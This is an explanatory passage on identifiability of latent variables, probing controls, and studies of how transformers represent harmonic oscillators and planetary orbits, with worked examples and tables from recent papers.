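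With enough variation of this kind, iVAE identifies the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. If the side information shifts only the averages, the recovered variables may still be linear mixtures of the true ones. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists further assumptions behind the guarantee: an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the latent variables, infinite data, and an optimiser that finds the best possible solution. Results depended heavily on the random seed in Locatello and colleagues' study, so the last assumption may not hold in practice.

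Successive video frames are related, but Darmois's construction treats observations as independent. Suppose m has a correlation of 0.9 with its value in the previous frame, and s has a correlation of 0.5 with its own. The covariance between the next u and the current v is then (0.5 − 0.9)/2 = −0.2. Since m and s have no covariance across frames, this reveals the rotation. But if both correlations were 0.9, the covariance between the next u and the current v would also be zero, and the rotation would again go undetected.

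Interventions can help distinguish the true variables from the rotated ones, because changing the mass while holding the speed fixed changes only one true variable but both rotated ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that methods for recovering causal variables typically need data from several interventions. The interventions must also separate the quantities. If every change to a text affects both its sentiment and its topic, the method recovers something that is neither.

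One can also assume sparsity, meaning that each latent variable affects only a few others, or only some of the observations. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that sparse connections, along with several other conditions, identify the individual concepts in a hierarchy of visual concepts, such as one where wheels and a frame make up a bicycle.

### What the 2026 theorems guarantee

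A predictive encoder receives pairs of related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, and learns to produce similar outputs for both. It has no decoder to reconstruct its input. To stop the encoder from giving every input the same output, the training method LeJEPA also pushes the outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* under which conditions such an encoder recovers the true latent variables.

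They assume N independent standard Gaussian latent variables that change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise. Let h(z) be the encoder's output for the observation that z produces. Among all encoders with standard Gaussian outputs, the average squared distance between h(z) and h(z′) is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if

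h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

Nonlinear functions of z are harder to predict than linear ones. If ρ is 0.9, a latent variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, but the correlation is 0.9² = 0.81 for the quadratic part of an output and 0.9³ = 0.73 for the cubic part. Any curvature in the encoder therefore increases the distance between consecutive outputs. The rotation cannot be determined because every latent variable has the same ρ.

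Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for latent variables that are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change with additive noise. If such variables are not Gaussian, at least one of the best encoders with uncorrelated outputs of unit variance is not linear. Only the Gaussian therefore guarantees recovery up to a rotation, which linear ICA cannot undo because it can't separate Gaussian sources.

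In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear fit recovered the latent variables from the encoder's outputs with an R² above 0.999, for anything from 2 to 2,048 latent variables. Klindt and colleagues then trained the encoder on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from the Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from an arm carrying out a task, R² was at most 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other with the same spacing between frames. The true angles, in turn, explained at most half of the variance in the encoder's outputs. These results suggest that the guarantee may offer little for data from a system pursuing a goal, but the task data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

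*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the remaining rotation by looking at which measurements each latent variable affects. Suppose we measure a ball's weight, its travel time, and the recoil of a target it hits. Mass affects weight and recoil, and speed affects recoil and travel time, which makes four links between variables and measurements. The rotated variables u and v each affect all three measurements, which makes six. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links.

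They prove that this recovers every latent variable up to order and sign under two further conditions. The first, Structural Diversity, is that no two latent variables affect the same set of observations. The second rules out effects that cancel. If recoil were m + s, raising m and lowering s by the same amount would leave it unchanged, so v would have no link to recoil. If recoil instead depends on the product of mass and speed, no fixed combination cancels in this way.

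Structural Diversity may fail for raw images. A pixel counts as affected by a latent variable if it responds to that variable in any appreciable share of cases. When an object can appear anywhere in the picture, its horizontal position, vertical position and size probably all affect every pixel, so they can't be distinguished by their number of links. The condition is more plausible when the data come from separate instruments, as in the example with the balls.

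Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider networks trained to predict labels, and show that the size of the representation matters. They assume that the probabilities of the labels are softmax(Wz), so that the labels depend on the latent variables only through the matrix W. Let n′ be the rank of W, which is the number of independent combinations of latent variables that affect the labels. If the representation has m dimensions and m is at least n′, every optimal encoder has the form

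h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where the final layer ignores ν(z). The part that affects the predictions is therefore linear in the latent variables. If m is smaller than n′, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones at sizes 2, 4 and 6, and both fitted almost perfectly at 8 and 10.

Even a large representation recovers only what the labels depend on. With ten classes, n′ is at most 9, and a factor that doesn't affect the labels may be missing from Az. Zhou and Klindt show two cases where single variables can be recovered under further assumptions. In the first, the classes determine how the latent variables are distributed, the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are latent variables, its values can't be negative, and training favours small values. Each dimension then matches one latent variable up to a positive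 scale. In the second, only a few latent variables are active at a time, and a sparse method can recover them from Az if the labels keep enough information to tell them apart.

### The same variables every time, or the true ones?

Several training runs can produce the same latent variables even if those variables are not the ones that generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the variables that generated the data.

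A training method that always stored the sum and difference of mass and speed, rather than mass and speed themselves, would be statistically identifiable, but all its runs would agree on the wrong variables. Disagreement between runs is more informative. The double pendulum's latent variables changed from run to run, so the runs cannot all have found the textbook variables.

Nelson and colleagues prove that the inner layers of many kinds of network are nearly the same on every run, up to a rotation, if the later layers hardly distort distances. ICA can then remove most of that rotation, provided the representation isn't Gaussian. To conclude that the resulting variables match the true factors, they need a similar assumption about the process that generated the data. On several benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA separated the factors about as well as some of the best specialised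 methods. This is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because the assumption about distances excludes the strongly nonlinear mixtures that the theorem allows.

### Calibrating a latent variable

Even a theorem that identifies individual latent variables does not determine their scale. Kong and colleagues count a latent variable as identified if it equals the true one after some invertible function. For balls of 1, 2, 4 and 8 kg, the latent variable could be the mass itself, the base-2 logarithm of the mass (0, 1, 2 and 3) or minus the mass (−1, −2, −4 and −8). With a suitable decoder for each, all three give equally good predictions. Someone therefore has to compare the latent variable with measured masses to find its scale. The number of measurements needed depends on what the theorem leaves undetermined.

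| Still open | Possible latent variable | Measurements that settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of d variables | (mass + speed)/√2 | At least d + 1 objects of known mass, to fit a direction |
| Order and sign, in standard units | −mass | Two objects of known mass that differ in nothing else |
| Order and an invertible function | log mass | Objects of known mass across the whole range |

These are minimum numbers for data without noise. In practice, one would measure more objects, keep some out of the fit, and vary speed and the other quantities at each mass. If the latent variable is a mixture, balls of equal mass but different speeds will have different values, and no single curve will fit.

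A linear probe alone can mislead here. A straight line fitted to the four balls predicts mass from its logarithm with an R² of only 0.92, although the latent variable determines the mass exactly. The logarithmic scale also affects steering. Adding 1 to the logarithm doubles the mass, so it adds 1 kg to the lightest ball and 8 kg to the heaviest. An experimenter who expected the same increase for every ball would wrongly conclude that steering had failed.

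Calibration shows how to read a latent variable, but the model may not use that variable separately from others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on two language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They took sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for these four concepts in features from sparse autoencoders. Most features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could detect all the concepts almost perfectly, though each concept was usually spread over about ten features. Yet steering the best feature for one concept often changed several others.

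### Are the true variables special?

All these theorems compare the learned variables with "true" ones. Joshi and colleagues argue that the true variables have no privileged existence and are only reference points for stating what can be recovered. What one can identify depends on the available interactions. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and cannot be told apart without a magnet.

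The true factors of the dSprites image dataset are the settings its designers chose for drawing the shapes. Horizontal and vertical position are natural settings, but their sum and difference locate a shape just as well, and a model that stored those would get a lower disentanglement score. Physicists also choose variables for convenience, and often describe two particles by their centre of mass and separation instead of their two positions because this simplifies the equations. So a low score may sometimes reflect the choice of reference variables, but that can't explain why scores differed so much between random seeds, because the reference was the same for all of them.

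The balls are a harder test because, with images from one dataset and Gaussian latent variables, nothing favours mass and speed over u and v, as Joshi and colleagues would expect. But u adds mass and speed in standard units, which depend on how much each varies in the dataset. In a second dataset with the same range of masses but a wider range of speeds, speed would count for less in u. Two balls with the same u in the first dataset could have different values in the second, so one cannot convert the first u to the second. Mass in standard units also changes between datasets, but one can always convert it back to kilograms. A ball's mass also predicts its weight on a scale and its behaviour in a collision, whatever other balls are in the dataset.

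Joshi and colleagues can accept this, since using several datasets and instruments widens the set of interactions. Their argument holds, but it doesn't make the choice of variables arbitrary, because each new kind of experiment rules out some of the alternatives. No experiment can distinguish mass from log mass, because each can be computed from the other, so choosing between them is a matter of convention.

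## The harmonic oscillator: testing whether a transformer uses a physical quantity

A latent variable can stand for a quantity that the network does not use in its computation. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as a verb's tense, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both. A high probe score can also come from the probe itself, the input, or the network's design, so researchers use controls to rule these out.

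### Controls for probes

A probe has its own parameters, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave every word one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

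| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe gains only 0.1 points on the real task and can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

The control has its own flaws. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels falls substantially when the hidden states come from a random model, so the control doesn't measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is a simple memory test because it gives "love" a single label, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. For sequence data, one can instead shuffle the labels of whole sequences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for parity (whether a count is odd or even). The real probes scored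 at least 0.9997 and the control probes between 0.498 and 0.502, which is chance.

Two other controls apply the probe to the raw input and to an untrained network of the same design. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports all three controls for SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step. A linear probe on its hidden states predicted a standard score of drug-likeness with an R² of 0.59. With shuffled labels, the probes fell to chance, which rules out memorising. But a probe on simple descriptors of the molecule, computed without any network, reached 0.61, so the result doesn't show that SynFlowNet computed anything. Probes on the untrained network scored within 0.005 of those on the trained one for drug-likeness and within 0.036 for every property tested. Training clearly changed SynFlowNet, because only the trained version generates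 good molecules, but these probes could not detect what it had learned.

If the property had been clearly easier to read from the trained network than from the raw input, that would have shown that the network's processing made it easier to read. If it had also been clearly easier to read than from an untrained network, that would have shown that the design alone, with random parameters, didn't explain the result. A network could pass all three controls and still not use the property.

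### Three ways to predict an oscillator's next point

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tried to show use as well as presence. They chose the harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, which obeys

d²x/dt² + 2γ dx/dt + ω₀²x = 0

Here x is the position, ω₀ is the natural frequency and γ sets the damping. With the velocity v = dx/dt and the state s = (x, v), the equation becomes ds/dt = As, where A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ).

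The transformers received positions and velocities at evenly spaced times and had to predict the next pair. They did not receive ω₀ or the time step Δt, which both varied between series, so they had to infer from the earlier points how the state changes in one step. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 models on 5,000 series of 65 points each. The models had one to five layers, one attention head per layer, and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers.

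They thought a transformer was unlikely to use the textbook solution, and proposed three numerical methods instead. Each method has an intermediate, which they define as a quantity the model uses in its computation that is neither an input nor an output. The last two columns of the table show what each method predicts for an undamped oscillator with ω₀ = 2 that starts at position 1 with velocity 0.

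| Method | Next state | Intermediate | Δt = 0.5 | Δt = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Weighted sum of recent states and their rates of change | AΔt | (1.00, −2.00) | (1.00, −6.00) |
| Taylor expansion | s + AΔt s + (AΔt)² s/2 + (AΔt)³ s/6 + … | (AΔt)ʲ | (0.50, −1.67) | (−3.50, 3.00) |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) s | e^(AΔt) | (0.54, −1.68) | (−0.99, −0.28) |

The multistep row uses the simplest version, s + AΔt s, and the Taylor row stops after the third power. Both are approximations that fail when the time step is long. The matrix exponential is the Taylor expansion continued without end, and it is exact for any step. Without damping, one step is

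x_(n+1) = cos(ω₀Δt) x_n + (sin(ω₀Δt)/ω₀) v_n

v_(n+1) = −ω₀ sin(ω₀Δt) x_n + cos(ω₀Δt) v_n

With Δt = 0.5, ω₀Δt is 1, so the position becomes cos 1 = 0.54 and the velocity becomes −2 sin 1 = −1.68.

### Four criteria, developed on y = wx

Kantamneni and colleagues first developed their tests on a simpler task. Each series had its own factor w. The model saw several pairs of x and y = wx, followed by a new x, and had to predict the new y. The obvious method is to compute w as an intermediate and multiply it by the new x, but a model can also find y without computing w. For example, if x = 0.5 and y = 0.1, and the new x is 0.25, the model could compute w = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. It could also get 0.05 by halving the old y, because the new x is half the old one.

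They state four criteria for a model's use of a method g with an intermediate I:

1. Encoding: if the model uses g, its hidden states should encode I.
2. Performance: if the model uses g, it should predict better when it represents I better.
3. Explained variance: the model uses g if and only if I explains almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. Intervention: the model uses g if and only if changing I to I′ in the hidden states changes the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′), where X is the input.

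The paper classifies encoding and performance as correlational evidence, explained variance as weak causal evidence, and intervention as strong causal evidence. "Weak causal" is too strong a label for explained variance, since measuring it doesn't change anything in the model.

On the toy task, small models often did not encode w, while larger ones usually encoded it linearly. Three models showed signs of storing w² instead. Models that encoded w better generally made better predictions. Kantamneni and colleagues also reversed the probe to predict the hidden states from w and w², which often explained much of the variance.

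The intervention replaced the hidden state with the reversed probe's prediction for w = 0.5, whatever the true w was. The model should then output half of x. This worked in 4 of the 25 models, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. Models that stored w² behaved as if w were sometimes 0.5 and sometimes −0.5, as expected, because both have the same square.

The successes are good evidence that those four models use w. But the toy task can't show how often the criteria are wrong, because nobody knows independently which method each model uses.

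### Results for the oscillator

The table gives scores for undamped oscillators, then for underdamped ones, which swing with shrinking amplitude. The encoding and explained variance scores are the best R² values any model reached.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Performance (correlation with encoding) | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
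| Explained variance | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Intervention (share of models that beat guessing) | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

For the intervention score, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a hidden state with one rebuilt from the intermediate alone and checked whether the model could still predict. With the matrix exponential, 18 of 25 models did better than guessing the mean of the data, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. Beating the mean is a weak test, but errors were also about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential.

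In a stricter test, they changed Δt or ω₀, recomputed the intermediate, and checked whether the predictions matched the new value. The matrix exponential again did best, even in the model whose hidden states were best explained by the other two intermediates.

They conclude that the transformer probably uses the matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), for undamped motion. This method scored highest on every criterion, and it is the only one that stays accurate for the long time steps in the data, which ranged up to a full period. They suspect the other two methods scored well only as by-products of the matrix exponential. To test this, they built artificial hidden states from e^(AΔt). The other methods' intermediates had about the same scores for encoding and explained variance in these states as in the real models. They acknowledge that the model might combine the matrix exponential with other methods.

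They report none of the three probe controls for these models. A linear probe on the raw input would probably have scored about 0, because reversing the sign of every position and velocity in a series leaves e^(AΔt) the same, and both versions are equally likely in the data. An untrained network would have been a more useful comparison. The performance criterion only partly replaces it, because a larger model may both predict better and give the probe more numbers to read from.

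### What explained variance can show

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) studies the same measure as the explained-variance criterion and calls it reverse predictivity. In a simulation with two latent variables, a linear probe could read both almost perfectly from a wide untrained network, but the variables explained only about 20% of the variance in its hidden states. They explained 99% in a network trained to output them with a penalty on large parameters. The measure can therefore reveal a misleading probe score.

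Without the penalty, the variables were just as easy to read from the trained network, but the share of variance fell to 78%. The network certainly used its representation of the variables, since a linear readout turned it into the output. Requiring "almost all the variance" is therefore too strict a test of use. A high share doesn't prove use either, and Kutluozen and colleagues treat it only as a necessary condition for meeting their strict definition of a linear representation.

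They also show that the number of independent quantities used to explain the hidden states limits how much of the variance can be explained. For an undamped oscillator, e^(AΔt) has three distinct entries that vary, while AΔt and its third power have two each, so some of the matrix exponential's lead in explained variance may come from its extra entry.

### Could another method fit?

Without damping, all three intermediates depend only on ω₀ and Δt, and any one of them determines both numbers except at special values such as half a period. A flexible enough probe that could read one intermediate could therefore read all three. The linear probes show only which form the hidden states store most directly, so the argument has to depend mostly on the interventions.

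The interventions support a claim about what the model stores, but not about how the model calculates it. The matrix e^(AΔt) turns one state into the next, and a model can estimate it from the series without knowing A or Δt. In the example above, the step from (1, 0) to (0.54, −1.68) gives the matrix's first column, and the following step then gives the second. "Uses the one-step transition matrix" would describe the finding more accurately than "uses the matrix exponential", which suggests that the model exponentiates something.

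Later work makes this reading plausible. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained two-layer transformers on one physical system and had them forecast another. They compared two strategies the models might use, estimating rates of change or estimating the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The transition probabilities implied by the models' forecasts had nearly the same leading eigenvalues as those of the true system, and these eigenvalues set the main timescales. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves that a class of deep transformers with simplified, linear attention can learn such a one-step rule from a noisy series, while a broad class of single-layer ones cannot.

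The candidate list also omits an exact method that Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, used for a similar oscillator:

x_(n+1) = a₁x_n + a₂x_(n−1)

Without damping, a₁ is 2cos(ω₀Δt) and a₂ is −1. If the positions so far are 1 and 0.54, the next is 2 × 0.54 × 0.54 − 1 = −0.42, which is correct. The same rule works for velocities. The rule's only varying coefficient, 2cos(ω₀Δt), is twice an entry of e^(AΔt). A model that used this recurrence could therefore score well on explained variance for the matrix exponential, and could still predict after its hidden state was rebuilt from that matrix.

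Changing Δt would distinguish the two methods. Suppose an intervention raises Δt from 0.5 to 1 after the positions 1 and 0.54. The matrix exponential starts from the current state and predicts −0.99. The recurrence also uses the previous position, which the intervention leaves unchanged, and predicts −1.45. Kantamneni and colleagues did change Δt, but did not compare the results with the recurrence's predictions.

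Duthé and colleagues also found that a single attention head can't always carry out the recurrence. Attention weights are never negative, so a head that multiplies its weighted average by one output number gives both past positions coefficients of the same sign. In their tests, such a head reproduced a stiff oscillator whose coefficients were both negative, but failed on a softer one whose coefficients had opposite signs. Adding a second head fixed this failure. The result doesn't rule out the recurrence in Kantamneni and colleagues' models, which also had residual connections.

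### Damping and the limits of the list

The scores for underdamped motion are much lower, and all three intermediates together explain less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the model may use a method outside their list. They also point out that damping adds more varying numbers to the matrices, and that decaying motion requires less precision to predict. They used much shorter time steps for these series. For short steps, e^(AΔt) is close to I + AΔt, where I is now the identity matrix, so linear probes can hardly distinguish the matrix exponential from the multistep method, which may explain why the two score almost the same.

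Models trained only on underdamped motion could also predict overdamped motion, in which the mass returns to rest without swinging. The paper takes this as a sign that the models use a numerical method, since the textbook formulas for the two cases differ. The result is good evidence against the textbook formula, but it doesn't distinguish between the one-step matrix and the two-term recurrence, since each covers both cases.

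A test of listed methods can only rank those methods, so if the true one is missing, a similar one may rank first. Kantamneni and Tegmark's later study of addition, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), reduces this problem by including a comparison that assumes no particular method. They proposed that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fitted the hidden states better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. They also found that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and that MLPs in layers 19 to 27, along with a few attention heads, turn it into the answer.

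## Planetary orbits: masses, ellipses and forces inside three networks

Under Newton's law of gravity, two bodies of mass m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. SciNet described circular orbits with Sun-centred angles and needed neither masses nor forces. Three later studies looked for masses, forces and the shapes of orbits in networks trained on planetary motion. They differ mainly in how much physics the researchers built into the network, and they reached very different results.

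### Learned numbers that match masses

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used NASA's record of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at 30-minute intervals over 33 years. They trained a graph network, which computes something for each pair of objects and then adds up the results for each object. It predicts accelerations in four steps:

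1. Each body i has one learned number v_i, which stays the same at all times.
2. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes their two numbers and the displacement between them, and outputs a vector e_ij that acts as the force on body i.
3. The force on the other body is −e_ij.
4. The acceleration of body i is the sum of its forces divided by its number:

a_i = (Σ_j e_ij) / v_i

Training adjusts the numbers and the small network together until the predicted accelerations match the observed ones. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1, because doubling every number and every force would leave the accelerations unchanged.

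The third step applies Newton's third law and the fourth applies his second. Together they explain why the learned numbers should be masses. The Earth's pull accelerates the Moon 81 times as much as the Moon's pull accelerates the Earth. Since the network must use equal and opposite forces, it can match both accelerations only if the Earth's number is 81 times the Moon's. Without the third law, the numbers could be almost any values that differ between the bodies, because the force function could compensate. The built-in laws make this latent variable identifiable up to a scale, which is set by the Sun.

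Over ten training runs, the learned masses differed from the true masses by 9.1% on average. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moon. If Venus's learned mass doubled, the force on Venus would double too and its acceleration would stay the same. The only observable effect would be a slightly larger pull on other bodies, which is barely detectable in the data.

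### From a force function to a formula

Ordinary regression fits the coefficients of a formula chosen in advance. Symbolic regression also searches for the formula itself by combining variables, constants and operations such as multiplication. Lemos and colleagues used a program called PySR, which keeps a population of candidate formulas, repeatedly alters them, and tunes their constants. PySR scores each formula by how much it improves the fit relative to the complexity it adds.

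They applied PySR to 500 examples of the trained force function. The inputs were the two learned numbers, the displacement d between the bodies and its length r, and the allowed operations were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the highest score was

F = −G v₁v₂ d / r³

Since d/r has length 1, the size of this force falls as 1/r², as in Newton's law. Searching the orbits directly for a formula would have taken far longer, partly because the masses were unknown. The neural network could estimate them by gradient descent, which a search over formulas can't use.

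Lemos and colleagues then replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses. The average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted from the real orbits after several months.

Lemos and colleagues therefore specified the role of mass, much as Tang and colleagues specified how charge works in their videos of colliding objects. Lemos and colleagues did not supply the inverse-square law or the product of the masses, but they acknowledge that the method worked only because of assumptions such as Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry.

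### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, left out those assumptions. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions of each star and its planets at intervals of a week or six months. They assigned each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, much as a language model predicts the next token. The input contained no masses, velocities or forces.

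On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. But planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would score above 0.998, judging by the errors in the paper. Longer forecasts are a better test, and at 100 steps ahead the transformer's mean squared error was still about a thousand times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer, meaning that they continued its training on a new task, to output the force on a planet. In the first test they used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the true force at 1% of the points. The predicted force vectors were poor at the remaining points. In the second test they fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and applied PySR to its predictions for others. They repeated this with five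 samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first formula does not include distance, and its value varies by less than a factor of two. The true force varies by a factor of almost 20,000 due to distance alone, because the simulated orbits range from 0.3 to 42 times the size of Earth's.

The formulas show that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go further, saying that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one test set and one fine-tuned network. If that network's predictions follow no short formula, symbolic regression will fit different accidental patterns in different samples. The differences between the formulas therefore don't show that the transformer has five laws.

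There may have been too few labels, or the masses may have been impossible to infer. Vafa and colleagues tested the first possibility with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces in each new case from those in the two most similar labelled cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples, so the labels were sufficient for a method that had the right variables.

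The second possibility is more serious, because a small planet's mass barely affects its path, for the same reason that Venus's mass was hard to estimate. But missing masses can't explain the whole failure. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal their masses, and PySR returned another wrong law, F ∝ m₁/e^r. In the solar-system test, they also scaled the forces so that each planet's mass dropped out.

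### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to test whether the transformer organises its inputs by their full physical state. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when a few examples fit many. After training on a few labelled examples, a network that organises orbits by masses, positions and velocities should give similar outputs for orbits in similar states.

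The probe is easiest to follow in a case with a few separate states. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes Vafa's picture of a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The input is the sequence of calls and the state is the frog's current pad. For a model already trained to predict the next call, the probe works as follows:

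1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 sequences of calls according to the pad where each one ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let φ(x) be the pad where sequence x ends, and m_D(x) the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probe computes two scores from pairs of sequences:

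R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the model treats sequences with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it separates sequences with different states. A model that always predicted 1 would get a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, so both scores are necessary. The table gives invented predictions for a frog that starts on pad 1.

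| Dataset | "right" (pad 2) | "right, stay" (pad 2) | "right, right" (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two sequences that end on pad 2 get the same prediction in three of four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. Their predictions match those for the sequence that ends on pad 3 in five of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A model that relied entirely on the pads would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, because two random labels agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect.

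With five pads, a transformer's most probable next call was always legal, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. The models were more likely to confuse pads that allow the same next calls, such as pads 2, 3 and 4, where the frog can move either way. A model only has to distinguish the ends of the row from the middle to predict which calls are legal next.

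The state of an orbit is continuous, so the probe replaces the random labels with random linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. It measures how similarly the fine-tuned copies treat two inputs by

I(x, x′) = − average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

and compares the result with the same quantity for a method that knows the true state. The two would match if the transformer generalised by state. In fact it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

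A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the state from training, as the paper's results on the board game Othello show. A transformer trained on Othello moves did no better on the probe than an untrained one (R-IB of 0.70 against 0.71, and D-IB of 0.62 against 0.84). But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. They give no scores for untrained networks on orbits. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which discusses the orbit result, also notes that different tests of whether a model has learned the underlying rules can lead to different conclusions.

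### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the transformer failed and whether a few changes could fix it. They first examined the 7,000 bins, each of which has its own embedding. The embeddings start out random, so the transformer has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. A linear probe from the embeddings of Vafa and colleagues' released model to the true coordinates reached an R² of only about 0.86. In these embeddings, a circular orbit appears as four blurred clusters.

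Liu and colleagues go too far in calling this a deal breaker, arguing that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances or forces. The same transformer predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must handle them well somewhere, and Liu and colleagues themselves allow that it might store the map nonlinearly. The 0.86 does show that bins make a simple physical relation unnecessarily hard to learn.

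In small experiments on sine waves, they found that the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

Halving the number of bins therefore reduces the unexplained share by a factor of 2.5, but makes the positions coarser. More data also helps, but the gains slowed at larger scales.

They avoided the trade-off by giving the transformer the coordinates themselves. But small errors in each predicted position then entered the next prediction and grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding noise to past positions during training made the transformer more tolerant of such errors. For every amount of training data they tried, the transformer trained with suitable noise predicted better than the best version with bins.

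Finally, they changed the context length, the number of past positions the transformer can use. The simulated planets moved around a star fixed at the origin, and GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, was 1 in every simulation. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to all layers and kept the best result for each quantity. The values below are approximate.

| Quantity | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
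|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Parameters of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The parameters are half the length of the ellipse (a), half its width (b), and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the star to the planet's closest approach. Liu and colleagues call the long-context model Keplerian, after the astronomer who first described orbits as ellipses, and the short-context model Newtonian. The probe scores changed gradually between context lengths of 2 and 100 positions.

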